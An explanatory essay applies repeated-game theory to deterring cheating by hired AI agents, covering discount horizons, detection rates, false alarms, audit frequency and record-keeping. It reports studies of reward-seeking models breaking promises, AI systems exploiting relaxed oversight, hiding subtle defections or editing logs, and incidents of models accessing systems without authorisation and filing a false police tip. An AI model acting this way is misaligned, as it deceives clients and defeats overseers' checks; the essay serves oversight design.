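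The way models are trained gives us reason to suspect that some models' goals stop at the end of a job. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. An episode is the stretch of activity that a score covers, but Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, warns that the word has two meanings. Developers may call any natural unit an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The second meaning, which is the one that matters for the model's goals, is the period over which training directly penalises the model for ignoring consequences. Training that runs from January to July can't directly penalise a model for ignoring what happens in August, and the period may be much shorter than those six months.

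Carlsmith illustrates this with an agent that can either take 1 each day or give 10 to the next day's agent. Developers score each day separately. If every agent gives, each one after the first gets 10, and if every agent takes, each gets 1. But an agent that received 10 ends up with 11 if it takes and 10 if it gives, and an agent that received nothing ends up with 1 if it takes and 0 if it gives. Taking scores one point more in both cases, so training reinforces it.

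Krueger and colleagues ran this kind of test, and simple agents trained with policy gradients, a basic method, did learn to take. But the result depends on the training method. Under some settings, agents trained with Q-learning gave almost 90% of the time, even though the method was meant to ignore rewards in later episodes. One method that selects among a population of agents also favoured giving. To find out how far ahead training pushes a model to look, a developer would have to check the actual method, and preferably run an experiment.

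A model that pursues only reward in the current episode ignores the next job, as the policy-gradient agents ignored the next day. If each job is its own episode, the client's refusals after the model cheats all fall in later episodes and don't affect its choice. The model may still be honest, but only when something within the job, such as an inspection that affects its score, makes honesty the higher-reward choice.

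Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on the goals that training might favour, describes several other possible horizons. A model might care only about the reward that follows from its current action, which could be a small part of an episode. It might instead treat its whole deployment as one long episode, so future jobs would count. The essay warns about this because a longer episode gives a model more time to seize control of its reward. It also describes models that want above all to remain in use and would give up reward now to do so.

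Training on short episodes doesn't guarantee short-sighted goals either. A model trained to collect gold coins in ten-minute episodes could learn the goal of getting as many coins as possible over all time, because that goal may earn the same score in training as one limited to the episode. Carlsmith gives arguments on both sides. Goals don't seem to come with time limits by default. For example, a model with five minutes to solve a maths problem might still have the goal of getting it solved after the five minutes are up. But training penalises a long-term goal whenever pursuing it reduces the model's reward now. A model that spent its five minutes writing a letter urging humanity to solve the problem within the next century would score badly.

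It isn't clear what unit of time a model would discount in. Carlsmith suggests it might be steps in a simulation or words exchanged with a user instead of days. If so, the agent would discount a client's return after six months no more than a return after six minutes. The earlier arithmetic about monthly and yearly jobs would still apply to the chance that the client or the agent has gone, but not to the agent's patience.

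*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether models seek reward. A model that wants a high score behaves identically to one that wants what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in a reinforcement learning run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training.

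The researchers trained two copies of the model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers, because a model told the grader's preferences in the prompt might disbelieve them or suspect a test. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The conflict is important because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that people want the same thing, and do it for their sake.

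In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish a coding task. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

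A second test, in which the model was pressured to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also tested trivial coding-style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on, while its choices among users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little.

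The late version's honesty depended on what it thought would be rewarded, but the experiment can't show how far ahead it was looking. Højmark and colleagues point out that their measure doesn't separate a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some further aim, such as avoiding modification. The first may not care about the next job at all, while the second may be extremely patient. Either could break the promise in this test, so a client can't use the result to estimate δ. The evidence also comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks.

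### Retirement and successors

Developers regularly retire models, often on dates they announce in advance. If a model's goals don't extend past its own period of use, that date is a known last round, and backward induction can start from it. Even a model whose main goal is to remain in use has little to lose by defecting once its replacement is certain.

Whether a retiring model has reason to care about its successor's fate depends on its goal. If its goal is the operator's profit, it has reason to care whether its successor loses clients. A model whose goal is to get gold coins over all time also has reason to care, if its successor will collect them too. A model whose goal is a high score for itself does not. The policy-gradient agents in Carlsmith's example wouldn't give up 1 unit of reward to give the next day's agent 10.

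Even slight concern for its successor can make an agent honest on its last job. Suppose the client would hold a cheat against the successor forever, so that the successor would earn 1 a round instead of 3. Discounted only by the patience of 0.99 and the 95% chance that the client returns, that loss is worth about 31.6 today. Cheating gains the retiring agent 2, so it should be honest if it values its successor's payoffs at least about 6% as much as its own. If it gives them no weight, or if the client lets the successor start with a clean record, it has no reason from these payoffs to be honest on the last job.

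Economists have studied the same difficulty in models of overlapping generations, where each player has a limited life but new players keep arriving. Benoît and Krishna derive a folk theorem for this case. Young players still have a future in the game, unlike old ones, so they can have their own reasons to reward an old player who behaved well.

A client could apply this idea by promising a reward to a model that retires with a clean record. Redwood Research suggests that developers might offer "retirement packages" to models that want influence, letting such a model do what it likes with its weights (the numbers that make up the model) in an isolated data centre. In the hiring game, the package would have to be worth more than 2 to the agent, and the client would have to discover any cheating before handing it over. The agent would also need a reason to believe the promise, since it can't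 retaliate after it retires. One reason could be that its successor will see whether the client kept the promise. Redwood Research notes that a later model might not settle for an isolated data centre.

### Arrangements that work without an exact figure

Nobody knows an AI agent's discount factor, so it is safer to choose an arrangement that doesn't depend on its exact value. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies such arrangements. A Blackwell equilibrium is a set of strategies that remains an equilibrium at every discount factor above some level. It is named after the mathematician David Blackwell, who introduced a similar requirement for single-agent decisions in 1962.

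Grim trigger in the hiring game passes this test because the same pair of strategies works at every δ from 1/2 up. A client who thinks the agent's δ is between 0.7 and 0.95 doesn't need a more precise estimate. Refusing to hire for three rounds after a cheat also passes, with a slightly higher minimum δ of 0.54. Tit-for-tat with Slantchev's payoffs fails, since it is subgame perfect only when δ is exactly 1/2. Cavounidis and colleagues add that their constructions don't require a constant δ, which is useful when the chance of replacement changes from month to month. None of this helps with an agent whose δ is below the minimum, such as one that cares only about the current episode.

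A drawback of the requirement is that it rules out most strategies that involve choosing at random. A player will randomise between two actions only if it expects the same total payoff from both. Suppose that punishing an offender lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 today and raises it by 1.25 in the next round. The punisher is indifferent only when δ is 0.8. At 0.81 it strictly prefers to punish, and at 0.79 it strictly prefers not to. It could be indifferent across a whole range of discount factors only if both actions gave it the same payoff today.

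When every player sees everything, the loss is fairly small. Friedman's equilibria still work, because the punishment in them is a return to an equilibrium of the stage game. Some of the harsher punishments in Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem don't, because they require the punishers to randomise. In one example, an opponent who could randomise freely could hold a player's payoff down to 1/2, but in a Blackwell equilibrium the opponent could not push it below 3/4.

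Misjudging the horizon does more harm when players can't see each other's actions. Cavounidis and colleagues describe two firms that see only whether the market price is high. It is high 90% of the time if both cooperate, 80% if one defects and 10% if both defect. A lone defection is hard to spot because it barely changes the odds. But if one firm sometimes defects at random, a rival that secretly defects at the same time cuts the chance of a high price from 80% to 10%. Random defection therefore helps the firms catch each other and raises what they can earn, but it only works if both know the discount factor δ precisely.

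The worst case is when each player gets a private, unreliable signal of what the other did, and the errors in the two signals are independent. In a prisoner's dilemma of this kind, where no signal ever proves what the other player did, the only sustainable outcome is for both players to defect in every round.

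## Measure how likely and how soon cheating is noticed

The calculations so far assume that the client notices every cheat before deciding whether to hire the agent again, which is unlikely if the client sees only the agent's own report. Game theorists call what players observe about each other's actions "monitoring". Monitoring is imperfect if the signals can miss a defection or falsely indicate one.

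### The chance of catching a cheat

Suppose the client checks each job, and if the agent cheated, the check catches it with probability q. If the client catches the cheating, it never hires the agent again. If the check misses it, the client never finds out. For now, assume the client never mistakes honest work for cheating and knows which agent did the work.

By cheating once, the agent gains 2. With probability q it also loses the job, which costs it 2 in every later round, or 2δ/(1 − δ) at today's value. Honesty pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

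q × 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, and so q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

At δ = 1/2, the threshold from before, the client has to catch every cheat. At δ = 0.9 it needs to catch only 11% of them, and at 0.99 only 1%. For the software-testing agent, whose effective discount factor is 0.85, the client needs to catch 18%. A patient agent values future business so much that even a small risk of losing it outweighs a gain of 2.

The agent acts on its own estimate of q, so a client that catches half of all cheating does not deter an agent that believes no one checks.

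The client's own estimate is hard to get right too, because the client only knows about the cheating it found. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, so the incidents are evidence about detection, not cheating. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. In August the company found a fourth, from January, in transcripts that the scan should have covered but had left out. The first scan therefore found at most three-quarters of the incidents, and less if others remain undiscovered. A client can get a better estimate by planting some faked jobs among the real ones and counting how many its checker finds.

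### False alarms

Most checks also flag some honest work. Let f be the probability that an honest job is flagged, and suppose the client dismisses the agent for good at the first flag. False alarms then weaken the incentive to be honest in two ways. Cheating raises the risk of dismissal by only q − f, because an honest agent already faces a risk of f. Keeping the client is also worth less, because an honest agent will probably be wrongly dismissed eventually, after 20 jobs on average if f is 5%.

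Let D be how much more an honest agent can expect if it has the job than if the client has dismissed it. It earns 2 more this round, and it still has the job next round with probability 1 − f. So D = 2 + δ(1 − f)D, which gives D = 2/(1 − δ + δf). Cheating once gains the agent 2 and costs it δ(q − f)D on average. Honesty pays if the cost is at least 2, which simplifies to

q ≥ (1 − δ)/δ + 2f.

| Share of honest jobs flagged (f) | Lowest q at δ = 0.9 | Lowest q at δ = 0.99 |
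|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 1% |
| 1% | 13% | 3% |
| 5% | 21% | 11% |
| 10% | 31% | 21% |

More patience shrinks (1 − δ)/δ towards zero but does not change 2f. If the checker flags cheating less than twice as often as honest work, the agent will cheat no matter how patient it is. The factor of two comes from the hiring game's payoffs, where the gain from cheating equals the loss from a round without work. If the gain were three times the loss, the checker would have to flag cheating more than four times as often as honest work.

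A second look at flagged jobs can help a lot. Suppose the first check flags 30% of cheats and 10% of honest jobs, which just fails at δ = 0.9. A more careful reviewer then clears 90% of the flagged honest jobs and mistakenly clears 10% of the flagged cheats. That leaves q at 27% and f at 1%, and the client now needs a q of only 13%. Anthropic's search for security incidents eventually used two stages like this. A cheap scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review identified only the same four incidents as serious, so the scan had flagged 2.3 million transcripts for each one.

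The client can also judge jobs in batches without telling the agent how each one went. Suppose the checker flags 15% of cheats and 10% of honest jobs, so dismissing the agent at the first flag doesn't deter cheating at any δ. Instead, the client waits for 20 jobs and dismisses the agent only if at least five are flagged. An honest agent has about a 4.3% chance of dismissal per batch, and cheating once raises this to about 4.7%. This increase deters cheating at δ = 0.999 but not at 0.998.

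Batches work because the client can reserve punishment for a run of bad results that honest work seldom produces. The agent must not see the results as they come in, because if it knew that none of its first 16 jobs had been flagged, it could safely cheat on the last four. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) shows a general version of this effect. When monitoring is imperfect and the interest rate is low, reporting accumulated information sooner reduces the possibilities for cooperation. With perfect monitoring, faster reporting has the same effect as a lower interest rate, so it helps cooperation.

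### Punishment when nobody has cheated

When monitoring is imperfect, a punishment severe enough to deter cheating will sometimes fall on an agent that did nothing wrong. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) shows this for a cartel, a group of firms that agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce. Demand varies at random, so a low price might mean that a rival secretly overproduced or that customers bought less.

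The firms in the model choose a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then go back to restricting output. A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. The cartel holds together if, for every firm, the extra profit from producing slightly more equals the expected loss from the higher risk of a price war.

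No firm ever overproduces in this equilibrium, so the firms all know that a low price reflects weak demand. They start the price war anyway, because if they ignored low prices, overproducing would carry no risk and each firm would do it. As in Friedman's theorem, the punishment is an equilibrium of the one-round game, so no firm gains by being the only one to deviate from it. Green and Porter used this to argue that recurring price wars might be how a successful cartel keeps its members in line, rather than a sign, as was commonly thought, that firms kept trying to form a cartel and failing.

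A client can do something similar by suspending the agent for a few rounds after each flag. If the checker flags 50% of cheats and 5% of honest jobs, a four-round suspension is just long enough to deter cheating at δ = 0.9. An honest agent does 20 jobs on average between suspensions and spends about one round in six without work. Its average payoff, discounted from the start, is about 2.7 a round, compared with about 2.4 under permanent dismissal and 3 with a checker that never makes mistakes. The client receives the same payoff as the agent in each of these rounds, so it loses just as much from the checker's mistakes.

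This makes the temptation to forgive even stronger than it was under grim trigger. If both sides follow the equilibrium, a flagged agent that protests its innocence is telling the truth, and the client knows it. But a client that lifts the suspension for this reason removes the only thing keeping the agent honest. The client may do better to reduce the agent's temptation to cheat, perhaps by giving it smaller jobs. Green and Porter note that firms in a cartel likewise do best to give up some profit in normal periods so that price wars can be rarer or shorter.

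### Delay

Suppose instead that the client always finds out about cheating, but reacts only L rounds after it began. An agent that has cheated once will lose the job anyway, so it may as well cheat in every round until then. It gains 2 a round for L rounds and then loses 2 a round forever. Honesty pays if the later rounds are worth at least as much to it today as the first L, which means

δᴸ ≥ 1/2.

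At δ = 0.9 the client has at most 6 rounds to react, and at δ = 0.99 it has 68. For the testing agent, with a δ of 0.85 and one job a month, the limit is 4 rounds. If δ reflects only the passage of time, more frequent jobs wouldn't give the client longer to react. The value of this agent's future business halves every four to five months, and the client has to react within that period whether the agent works monthly or daily, though an agent that works daily can cheat more times before the client reacts.

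A false tip to the Philadelphia police shows how long an AI model's action can go unnoticed. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders, saying it might have information about one of the cases. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7, 81 days after the tip was submitted. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip had been in the website's records the whole time, but it had gone to spam and never reached investigators.

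There is no sign that the model was cheating for gain. Its task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to ABC News, its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the incidents it covers into four categories, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and describes the incidents' real-world impact as minimal.

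Considered only as a delay, though, 81 days is about 12 rounds for an agent with one job a week, which is too slow at δ = 0.9 but quick enough at 0.99. For an agent with one job a day, it is 81 rounds, which is too slow even at 0.99.

### A limit that applies to every arrangement

Each of these calculations assumed a particular rule for the client, and a cleverer rule might do better. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved a limit that no rule can get around. In any equilibrium of a repeated game with imperfect monitoring, and for any defection a player might consider,

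deviation gain ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ).

The deviation gain is what the player would gain in a round by defecting, before any punishment. Detectability is how much the defection changes the distribution of signals. All three quantities are averages over all rounds, with earlier rounds counting for more. The limit holds whether the signals are public or private, and even if a neutral mediator collects them all and advises the players.

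To calculate detectability, find how much defection changes the probability of each possible signal, as a fraction of that signal's normal probability. Then square these fractions and average them, using the normal probabilities as weights. Suppose a signal correctly reports a player's action 55% of the time. If the player defects, the probability of a "cooperated" signal falls by 18%, from 55% to 45%, and the probability of a "defected" signal rises by 22%, from 45% to 55%. The weighted average of the squares is about 0.04. For a signal that is correct 90% of the time, it is about 7.

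Payoff variance appears in the formula because a threat deters defection only if the player's future payoff differs between good and bad signals. Green and Porter's price wars are one source of this variance.

The proof has three steps:

1. If defecting doesn't pay in some round, it must lower the player's expected future payoff by enough to cancel the gain. A defection can do this only through the signals. If it barely changes their probabilities, the future payoff has to swing widely from one signal to another. This sets a minimum variance for the future payoff after each round.
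2. Those swings have to come from real payoffs in later rounds, and fairly soon, because discounting shrinks anything distant. Adding up the variances over the whole game shows that the swings needed in all rounds together can't exceed what the variance of the round-by-round payoffs allows.
3. Averaging over the rounds turns this into a limit on the average gain from defecting.

Earlier results considered one history at a time, and their limits on the gain that players can deter grew in proportion to 1/(1 − δ). But the same future payoffs can't provide the strongest possible punishment for every earlier round at once. Accounting for this gives a limit that grows roughly with the square root of 1/(1 − δ). With the other terms held fixed, raising the discount factor δ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the largest gain that players can deter by a factor of 3.3, compared with about 10 under the earlier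 limits.

Sugaya and Wolitzky apply their result to a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 2 and the other gets −1. Each player's action produces a separate signal that is correct with probability π. The players' average payoff can't be higher than

1 − (1/5) × (1 − δ)/δ × π(1 − π)/(2π − 1)²,

or 1/2 if that is larger.

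| Signal accuracy (π) | Payoff ceiling at δ = 0.9 | Payoff ceiling at δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 55% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 60% | 0.87 | 0.99 |

At 55% accuracy and δ = 0.9, the formula gives 0.45, so the ceiling is 0.5. By the same calculation, the two players can never both cooperate. They could average 0.5 only if one cooperated and the other defected in every round. At δ = 0.99 the ceiling rises to 0.95, and both can cooperate in at most 90% of rounds, again with earlier rounds counting for more. These are upper limits, and the players may achieve less.

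Sugaya and Wolitzky also proved a partial converse for signals that everyone sees. If detectability is large enough compared with 1 − δ, and no signal is too rare, the players can sustain almost any payoffs that are better for each of them than the one-round equilibrium. Their proof also requires a separate signal for each player and enough variety in the possible payoffs. So an agent's patience is little evidence that it will cooperate unless we also know how detectable its defections are.

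### What a capable agent can hide

The limit applies to every possible defection, so an arrangement has to deter subtle ones as well as obvious ones. Suppose δ = 0.9 and the client catches half of all fully faked reports, far more than the 11% needed to deter them. The agent could instead skip only the most tedious tests, which gains it 0.2 rather than 2. If the client would catch this 1% of the time, the agent's expected loss is 0.9 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.18, which is less than the gain. The agent therefore has reason to skip those tests on every job, even if it would never fake a whole report.

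A more capable agent is likely to be better at finding defections like these. It may be able to work out which tests the client reruns and which logs someone reads, and it can make a false report look like an honest one. The client estimates q from cheats that somebody caught or planted, but the agent can choose ones nobody thought of. An estimate made for one model may therefore be too high for its successor.

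Many small, fast actions cause a similar problem, because each cheat may leave less evidence. Suppose the client splits each monthly job into ten smaller ones, each with a tenth of the payoffs. If δ was 0.9 for a month, it is about 0.99 from one small job to the next, so the client would need to catch only about 1% of cheats instead of 11%. But if a small cheat leaves only a tenth as much evidence, q also falls tenfold and the agent is no easier to deter. *Informational Requirements for Cooperation* (2022), an earlier version of Sugaya and Wolitzky's paper, gives an example in which signals arrive at random moments, at a rate that depends on what the players do. In that example, playing more often leaves the limit unchanged because each round carries less information.

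Splitting the work can even make things worse. If the checker wrongly flags 1% of jobs whatever their size, the client needs to catch 13% of cheats on the monthly jobs and about 3% on the small ones. A checker that catches 15% of the big cheats and 1.5% of the small ones is therefore good enough for the monthly jobs but not for the small ones. Abreu and colleagues found that, when monitoring is imperfect and interest rates are low, letting partners change their actions more often leaves less room for cooperation.

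### Clients who trust an agent check it less

Checking takes time and money, and a client that has checked fifty jobs and found nothing wrong will probably start to skip some. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions*, define trust as choosing not to check. An observer can therefore measure trust without knowing what goes on inside the person or the AI system.

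One model has a population of 100 players who tend to copy whichever strategies have the highest payoffs. Pairs play a game for an average of 50 rounds, and checking whether a partner cooperated reduces a player's payoff. A tit-for-tat player checks in every round. A trusting player starts the same way, but once it has seen enough cooperation (three rounds in the main version), it checks only a quarter of the time. If it catches its partner defecting, it goes back to tit-for-tat and never trusts that partner again. Another strategy exploits trusting players by cooperating until they check less often and then defecting in every round.

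In the prisoner's dilemma, trusting was the most successful strategy when checking had a moderate cost. Adding both the trusting and the exploiting strategies to the population increased cooperation at every checking cost the researchers tried. So players can have good reason to check less, even when some partners are waiting to take advantage of it. But cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell when trusting players checked 4% of the time instead of 25%. Perret and colleagues compare the exploiting strategy to an AI system that behaves well until its developers or auditors relax their oversight.

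The same two rates lead to opposite results in the hiring game. Suppose a check always reveals a cheat and never wrongly flags honest work. At δ = 0.9, honest work is worth 30 to the agent. If the client checks a quarter of jobs, cheating on every job is worth about 22, so the agent stays honest. If the client checks 4% of jobs, cheating is worth about 39, so the agent cheats. A client that gradually lowers its checking rate from a quarter to 4% could therefore lead the same agent to switch from honest work to cheating. The model fixes the checking rates, so it can't show whether players would learn to stop relaxing checks in time.

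Checking less does reduce false alarms. Perret and colleagues found that trust increased cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma most when players made mistakes in about 2–3% of their actions. A trusting player doesn't see most of these mistakes, so it retaliates less often than a tit-for-tat player, which retaliates against every one.

The client can therefore look for the lowest rate that still deters cheating. If it checks a random share p of jobs and dismisses the agent at the first flag, honesty pays when

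p ≥ (1 − δ)/(δ(q − 2f)),

where q and f are now the chances that a check flags a cheat and an honest job. For a checker with q = 50% and f = 5%, the client has to check at least 28% of jobs at δ = 0.9, or 2.5% at δ = 0.99. At the 28% rate, an honest agent lasts 72 jobs on average before a wrongful dismissal, compared with 20 if the client checks every job. The agent must not be able to tell which jobs the client will check, since otherwise it can cheat on the rest. The client also has to keep paying for checks that it expects to find nothing, so it may be safer to fix the rate in advance than to leave it to staff who have come to trust the agent.

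## Choose how much history to keep and show

A client that forgets each job as soon as it ends can't punish cheating, because an agent that cheated last month looks the same as one that was honest. The agent then loses no future work by cheating, so it should take the 5 every time. The strategies described so far need little memory, though. Grim trigger requires the client to remember only whether the agent has ever cheated, and tit-for-tat requires only the last round.

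The visible history is the number of past rounds that a player can see when it decides. It can be shorter than the stored history. For example, a platform could keep every job on file and show clients only the last ten. Theory and experiments with language models give nearly opposite reasons to be careful about showing everything, even though more information seems to leave less room for cheating.

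### One visible round can be enough

Pei (2024), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, studies a seller that meets a long line of consumers, each of whom buys once. In every period the seller chooses high or low effort while the consumer decides whether to trust it, perhaps by buying the premium product instead of the basic one. Consumers see how often the seller chose each level of effort in the last K periods, but not in what order. A few sellers may be commitment types, which make a high effort whatever their incentives. The rest are strategic types, which do so only when it pays. These payoffs for a strategic seller fit the model:

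| | Consumer trusts | Consumer doesn't trust |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 3 | −1 |
| Low effort | 4 | 1 |

Low effort earns the seller more in any single period. If the seller could commit to high effort forever, and consumers knew this, it would earn 3 a period, which economists call its commitment payoff. Pei proves that a patient seller can get approximately this much in every equilibrium, as long as K is at least 1. The classic reputation theorem assumes that consumers see the whole history.

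The case of K = 1 shows why so little memory can be enough. Today's effort affects the future only through what the next consumer sees, so its future benefit is the same whether the seller's last effort was high or low. But high effort lowers the seller's payoff today by 1 when the consumer trusts it and by 2 when the consumer doesn't. A seller willing to give up 2 to repair a bad record would also give up 1 to keep a good one. So a seller that lets a good record lapse will never repair it, and can exploit a good record only once. If sellers stay in business long enough and at least a few are commitment types, nearly every good record consumers see belongs to a seller about to make a high effort again. Consumers therefore trust good records, and any seller can earn 3 a period by keeping one.

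The hiring game doesn't fit this argument well. Honest work lowers the agent's payoff by 2 when a client hires it and by nothing when nobody does, so the agent gives up more by working honestly when it is trusted. Pei shows that the guarantee can fail in such cases. A seller could repair its record at little loss while nobody trusted it and then exploit the regained trust, which would make good records less reliable. Pei's consumers also learn how much effort the seller made even when they didn't trust it, whereas an agent that nobody hires adds nothing to its record. The theorem shows how little memory a reputation can require, but it doesn't guarantee that an AI agent will work honestly.

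### A longer record can make buyers too forgiving

Pei's other main result is that consumers get approximately the highest payoff available to them in every equilibrium only if K is below a cutoff.

Suppose consumers trust the seller only when they are at least 80% confident of high effort, and the seller lapses into low effort in one period out of every K. Each consumer sees one lapse in the last K periods but doesn't know when it happened, so the consumer puts the chance of another lapse today at 1/K. If K is 4, this chance is 25%, and the consumer doesn't trust the seller. If K is 5, it is 20%, which is just low enough for the consumer to trust the seller. The seller can therefore lapse in every fifth period without losing anyone's trust, which raises its average payoff from 3 to 3.2.

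In general the cutoff is 1/(1 − x), rounded up, where x is the confidence consumers need. It is 2 for consumers who need 50% confidence, 5 for 80% and 10 for 90%. Good equilibria may still exist at or above the cutoff, but consumers can't count on being in one.

Each consumer cares only about a single purchase. Refusing to trust a seller with one lapse on a long record would help deter future lapses, but only later consumers would benefit. For today's consumer, that one lapse hardly changes the odds, so refusing isn't worthwhile. Pei's explanation is that a larger K weakens the incentive to punish.

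Something similar can happen in the hiring game if each client hires only once. Such a client will hire if the chance of honest work is at least 1/3. Suppose clients see only how many of the last two jobs were honest, and the agent alternates between honest work and cheating. Every client sees one of each and puts the chance of honest work at 1/2. Hiring is then worth 1.5 on average and refusing is worth 1, so they all hire. The agent averages 4 a round, and the clients average half of what they would get if the agent were always honest.

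A client that repeatedly hires the same agent suffers the consequences of its own leniency, so it has a better reason to punish a single lapse than a one-time client does. A platform could punish lapses on behalf of one-time clients by automatically suspending an agent after it cheats, whatever the next client would prefer. If the platform can't enforce suspensions, it could show clients a shorter record. Showing the date of each lapse would defeat an agent that cheats on a regular schedule, but the agent could switch to cheating at random.

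### Records that the seller can erase

A record is also less useful if the seller can remove parts of it. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) gives the example of sellers on sites such as eBay who get bad reviews deleted by bribing customers or threatening to sue them. It cites a study by Nosko and Tadelis in which 99.3% of eBay reviews were positive, although many buyers were dissatisfied.

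In this model, an honest firm always supplies high quality and never erases anything. An opportunistic firm chooses its quality each period and can then pay a small fee to erase that period's entry in its record. Consumers see the remaining entries, but they don't know how many are missing or how old the firm is. Pei proves that if firms have a long enough expected life, an opportunistic firm's average payoff is close to the lowest that consumers can force on it. This holds in every equilibrium, even if only a small share of firms are opportunistic.

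Two limits on how fast a firm can earn trust explain the result. Suppose high quality costs the firm 1 a period, erasing an entry costs 0.2, and the firm earns 1 from supplying high quality to a consumer who trusts it. If the firm supplies low quality and erases the entry, it saves 0.8 and keeps its existing record. It will therefore supply high quality only if one more good entry adds at least 0.8 to the present value of its future earnings. At δ = 0.9, those earnings can't be worth more than 20, because the firm can earn at most 2 a period. Consumers must therefore trust it fully after no more than 22 good entries, or it will stop supplying high quality.

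But consumers have good reason to distrust short records. If honest firms last 1,000 periods on average, they spend only about 2% of their lives with fewer than 22 entries. An opportunistic firm that keeps cheating and erasing can have a short record its entire life. Even if 90% of firms are honest and the other 10% do this, only about one short record in six belongs to an honest firm. The longer honest firms last, the more suspicious a short record looks, and the longer it takes to earn trust.

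When earning trust takes longer than an opportunistic firm is willing to wait, some opportunistic firms must reveal themselves by leaving a bad entry on the record. The remaining firms then look more trustworthy. A firm that reveals itself gets the minimum payoff from then on, so it would do so only if building a reputation were worth barely more than that minimum. An opportunistic firm's payoff from the start is therefore also close to the minimum.

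Honest firms could make a short record look less suspicious by showing only part of their own records, but Pei finds that this raises the opportunistic firm's payoff only if honest firms are already very common. Suppose consumers need 80% confidence and only 70% of firms are honest. If firms live long enough, an opportunistic firm then gets close to the minimum payoff under every disclosure policy honest firms could adopt.

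An AI agent that can edit its own logs, or choose which jobs to list in its portfolio, is in the same position as the opportunistic firm. The result depends on buyers not knowing how many entries are missing. A client could number its jobs in sequence and keep the log somewhere the agent can't write to, so a deleted job would leave a visible gap.

### Language models that see more of the past

These theorems assume that buyers draw correct conclusions from a record. Language models may not. In *The Memory Curse*, a study from May 2026, researchers had copies of the same model play each other repeatedly while they varied how many past rounds the copies could see. They tested seven open models in four games:

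- In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation paid 200 each and mutual defection 100 each. A player that defected alone got 300.
- In a public goods game, three players each chose whether to put a point into a pool, which grew by half before everyone shared it equally.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claimed between 2 and 5 points. Both got the lower claim, but the lower claimant also got a bonus and the higher one a penalty. Cooperating meant claiming 5.
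- In a trust game, mutual cooperation paid 10 each and mutual defection 4 each.

The models knew that each round had a 99% chance of leading to another, and the researchers told them to maximise their long-run total payoff. Each game ran for up to 500 rounds, and the models could see between 0 and 80 past rounds. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma if the chance of another round, δ, is at least 1/2, so a δ of 0.99 was well above the threshold.

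These are the shares of choices that were cooperative in some of the settings:

| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3% | 93% | 58% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0.2% | 51% | 33% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
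| Mistral-7B, trust game | 15% | 38% | 39% | 35% |

With no history, cooperation was usually low, as the theory predicts. One or two rounds of history often raised it sharply. But cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 92.1% with two visible rounds to 20.6% with 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed above 90% at every length from two rounds up. The same model's cooperation could stay steady in one game and collapse in another, so a good result in the prisoner's dilemma is weak evidence of how a model will behave in a different game.

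The researchers suggest that the declines begin when a stray defection provokes a retaliation. Both remain visible for up to 80 rounds, and the models come to treat them as a settled pattern. When Gemma-3-12B could see two rounds of the trust game, it reasoned that cooperating could break a run of defections. When it could see 80 rounds, it wrote that its partner "continues to consistently choose A1", the label for defecting, and decided to keep defecting too.

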